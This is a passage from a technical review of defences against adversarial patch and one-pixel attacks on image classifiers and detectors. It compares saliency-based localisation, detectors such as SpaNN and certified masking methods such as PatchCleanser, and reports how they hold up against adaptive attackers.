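$$T = \tilde{s} + \lambda Q$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the median score, $Q$ is the interquartile range of the scores, and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen in advance. ADAV paints every box whose score is above the threshold in a neutral colour and runs the detector again. Since it can select several small boxes, it can also cover an irregularly shaped patch.

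Mu tested ADAV on 100 clean dashcam videos and on the same videos with moving patches added digitally. ADAV flagged 95% of the attacked frames when the patch was at least 80% of its full width, but only 52% when the patch was smaller. The next table gives the detector's speed and its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds objects.

| | Score under attack | Score on clean video | Frames per second under attack | Frames per second on clean video |
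|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovers more than half of the performance lost to the attack and loses little on clean video, mainly because it usually skips the saliency map there. The earlier frame also lets ADAV map what accounts for the change in prediction, which is more useful than mapping what supports the present one. A defender against one-pixel attacks who has an earlier frame from the same camera could use it to get the likely original label, then directly compute the gradient of the margin between that label and the predicted one.

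Mu argues that attackers who change the patch over time would still have to get past the comparison between frames, but reports no test against an attacker who designs the patch to evade the localisation step.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Hayes expected that an attacker confined to a small region would struggle even if they knew about the defence. Once the patch is strong enough to trigger the mask, the mask removes it from the classifier's input, and the attacker gets no more information about how to improve it.

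Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested this with an adaptive attacker, who designs the patch against the classifier and the defence together. They attacked Hayes's defence and Naseer and colleagues' local gradient smoothing, which suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and doesn't use the classifier's gradients. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images.

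| Patch size in pixels | Hayes, unaware attacker | Hayes, adaptive attacker | Smoothing, unaware attacker | Smoothing, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% | 78% | 14% |
| 52 by 52 | 49% | 8% | 75% | 5% |
| 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% | 71% | 3% |

The attackers in this test could place patches only in the corners of the image, so they were weaker than many real attackers would be.

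A step that either masks a region or leaves it alone has no useful slope, so an attack that improves its patch by following gradients gets stuck there. That doesn't mean that no successful patch exists. Chiang and colleagues got the search moving again by replacing the masking step with a simpler approximation when they computed the attack's gradients. A defence's accuracy against attackers who are unaware of it is a poor guide to how well it will work once the method is known.

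They also tested smaller patches, of 2 by 2 pixels, on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, their networks classified 25.4% of attacked images correctly. Hayes's defence raised this to 43.3% against the unaware attacker, but the adaptive attacker reduced it to 20.2%, slightly below the result with no defence. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.3% to 47.1%.

### Do later defences hold up better?

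Chen and colleagues tried to defeat Jujutsu, their own defense, by training patches to produce the target label while keeping their saliency low, so that the box would land elsewhere. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, because the patch has to influence the label and the saliency map measures that influence.

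The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a saturated input can have a large effect and a small gradient. The attacks may also have been too weak to test the defence well. Training a single patch took about 18 days on one image collection, even with a simplified map, so Chen and colleagues used far fewer training images than for their ordinary patches. Their patches also had to work on any image, while each of Chiang and colleagues' patches had to fool the classifier on only one.

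Another of their attackers designed patches to survive a partial repair. These patches succeeded 28% to 60% of the time, depending on the image collection, when the defender refilled only half of the box. Refilling the whole box reduced the average success rate from 48% to 22%. On ImageNet, 23.5% of these attacked images escaped detection.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, see the fixed threshold as a weakness that many defences share. Once the defender has chosen one, an attacker can adjust the patch so that the image looks normal at that threshold. Their detector therefore uses many thresholds and examines how the pattern changes from one to the next. It also replaces gradients with activations from the network's first convolutional layer, which it adds up over all the filters to get a single map $M$. For each threshold $\beta$, it marks the positions with

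$$M_{ij} \ge \beta \, \max(M)$$

The standard version uses 20 values of $\beta$, from 0 to 0.95. At each value, SpaNN groups adjacent marked positions into clusters, requiring at least four neighbouring positions. It records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, and the mean and spread of the distances within clusters. A small neural network then predicts from these 80 numbers whether the image contains a patch.

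In an ImageNet test with clean images and successful single-patch attacks, SpaNN's accuracy was about 96.7%. Themis, an older detector with fixed thresholds, did slightly better at 97.7%. With two patches per image, SpaNN stayed at 96.6% while Themis fell to 63.9%.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained patches to evade SpaNN, in a test on detecting people in photographs. As the patches got better at evading SpaNN, their ability to fool the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This result is better than that of Hayes's defence, but it covers one kind of attack on one image collection. SpaNN only detects attacks, though Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that future work could use its clusters to help identify and remove patches.

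In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of patch attack. Adaptive attackers could substantially bypass many of the defences, but some held up relatively well, including PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model that is hard to attack through its gradients.

Zheng and colleagues also found that NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. As with single pixels, a defence can undo an attack without locating the change accurately.

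None of the 11 defences, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, uses the detector's input gradient to find patches. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes locating a patch and then masking or repainting it as a common strategy, but most of its examples locate the patch using sharp changes in colour, disorderly texture or a network trained to recognise patches.

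### Guarantees from masking

A defender can do without saliency maps by covering every possible patch location in turn. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) does this for patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels. It slides a 7 by 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each position, which takes 676 runs for a CIFAR-10 image. Because the square is two pixels wider than the largest patch, it hides the patch completely at a 3 by 3 group of neighbouring positions, and the attacker can't influence those nine predictions.

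In the simplest version, each 3 by 3 group of predictions votes for a label if all nine agree, and abstains otherwise. If groups vote for different labels, the method raises an alarm.

The guarantee applies when every group in the clean image votes for the correct label. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, at least one group is unaffected and still votes for that label. If any group votes for another label, the method raises an alarm; otherwise, it returns the correct label. This holds even if the attacker controls all the other predictions, so knowing the defence does not help an adaptive attacker.

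The full version uses average confidence instead of unanimity, with an adjustable threshold. On CIFAR-10, one setting gave a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a guarantee for 43.8% of images, and another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. For patches of the same size, Chiang and colleagues reached 47.8% and 30.3% by tracking the largest and smallest values each unit in the network could take. Their guarantee is stronger, though, because it ensures the correct label, while McCoyd and colleagues guarantee either the correct label or an alarm.

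PatchCleanser, a later method, also guarantees the correct label. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. If the classifier's predictions under the single masks disagree, the defender tries every second mask on the images with minority predictions. The defender accepts a minority prediction that never changes, because the first mask has presumably hidden the patch. The guarantee applies to clean images that keep their correct label under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and guaranteed the correct label for 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

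Masks that hide the real object are a problem here too. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser could guarantee correct classification for only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs with normally trained networks. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can cover the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the networks on masked signs raised the share to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

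The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, since with 36 masks there are 666 single masks and pairs to check. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's.

A defender's image may already contain a patch. Earlier masking methods can certify a clean image in advance, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can't certify a successfully attacked version of it. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the attacked image's label, so the predictions no longer all agree. MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to work out whether the input contains a patch, and achieves a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

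### What carries over to a single pixel

The step that makes patches easy to find doesn't work for a single modified pixel, because Hayes's minimum area would discard a lone salient pixel and wide averaging would obscure it. Hayes also measured the effect of making the modified region less dense. The attacker always changed 2% of the image's pixels, but could scatter them over a larger area.

| Area over which the attacker could scatter the pixels | Original label restored |
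|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 98.0% |
| 5% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 29.9% |
| The whole image | 4.6% |

The scattered pixels fooled the undefended classifier slightly more often than the compact patch did, so they influenced the label at least as much. The defence failed because the influential pixels no longer formed a dense region. A single modified pixel doesn't form one either, but averaging over 3 by 3 pixels might still help find the right neighbourhood, because pixels next to a vulnerable one are often vulnerable too.

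It is less clear whether SpaNN could detect a single modified pixel. It needs four neighbouring positions in the first layer's output to form a cluster. With 3 by 3 filters, one pixel can affect a block of nine positions, so a strong change could form a small cluster. However, SpaNN's small network was trained on patches, and nobody seems to have tested it on one-pixel attacks.

Jujutsu's transplant test would probably miss most one-pixel attacks. A universal patch still works when it is moved to a new photograph, but a one-pixel attacker chooses a position and colour for one particular image. Replacing the suspect pixel in its own image is a better test.

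Single-pixel localisation needs adaptive evaluation just as much as patch localisation does, because its published rates come from attackers who ignored the defence. A one-pixel attacker has far fewer values to adjust than a patch attacker, but often has many pixels to choose from. Zhao and colleagues found roughly 42 per vulnerable image on VGG16. Suppose a method finds each of them 98% of the time, roughly Esipov's rate without gradients, and its failures are independent. It would find all 42 with probability $0.98^{42}$, or about 43%, so an attacker who could check them all would have at least one pixel that the method misses in about 57% of these images. The true figure is probably lower, because failures probably cluster in certain images. A gradient method with a localisation rate of 9.1% would miss far more of the attacker's pixels.

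Guarantees against patches carry over best to single pixels. Chiang and colleagues note that protection against a square patch also covers any smaller shape that fits inside it, including a single pixel. A defence built only for single pixels can also use smaller masks. To cover a 32 by 32 image with 36 masks, PatchCleanser needs masks of 9 by 9 pixels against a 5 by 5 patch, but only 6 by 6 against a single pixel. The smaller masks hide less than half as much of the picture, so the guarantee should hold for more images.

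Chiang and colleagues also adapted their own method to scattered pixels. If grey values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel can move a first-layer unit $z_i$ by at most its largest weight:

$$|z'_i - z_i| \le \max_j |W_{ij}|$$

They carry these limits through the rest of the network. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, changing any one pixel cannot change the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed the correct label for 40.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 48.4%. Random ablation, which classifies copies of the image with most pixels hidden at random, guaranteed it for 68.6%, with a clean accuracy of 78.3%. Neither method identifies the pixel an attacker changed, but masking can narrow the search. If only one 6 by 6 mask changes the predicted label of an attacked image, the modified pixel is probably among the 36 pixels underneath, and the defender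 can test those one by one.
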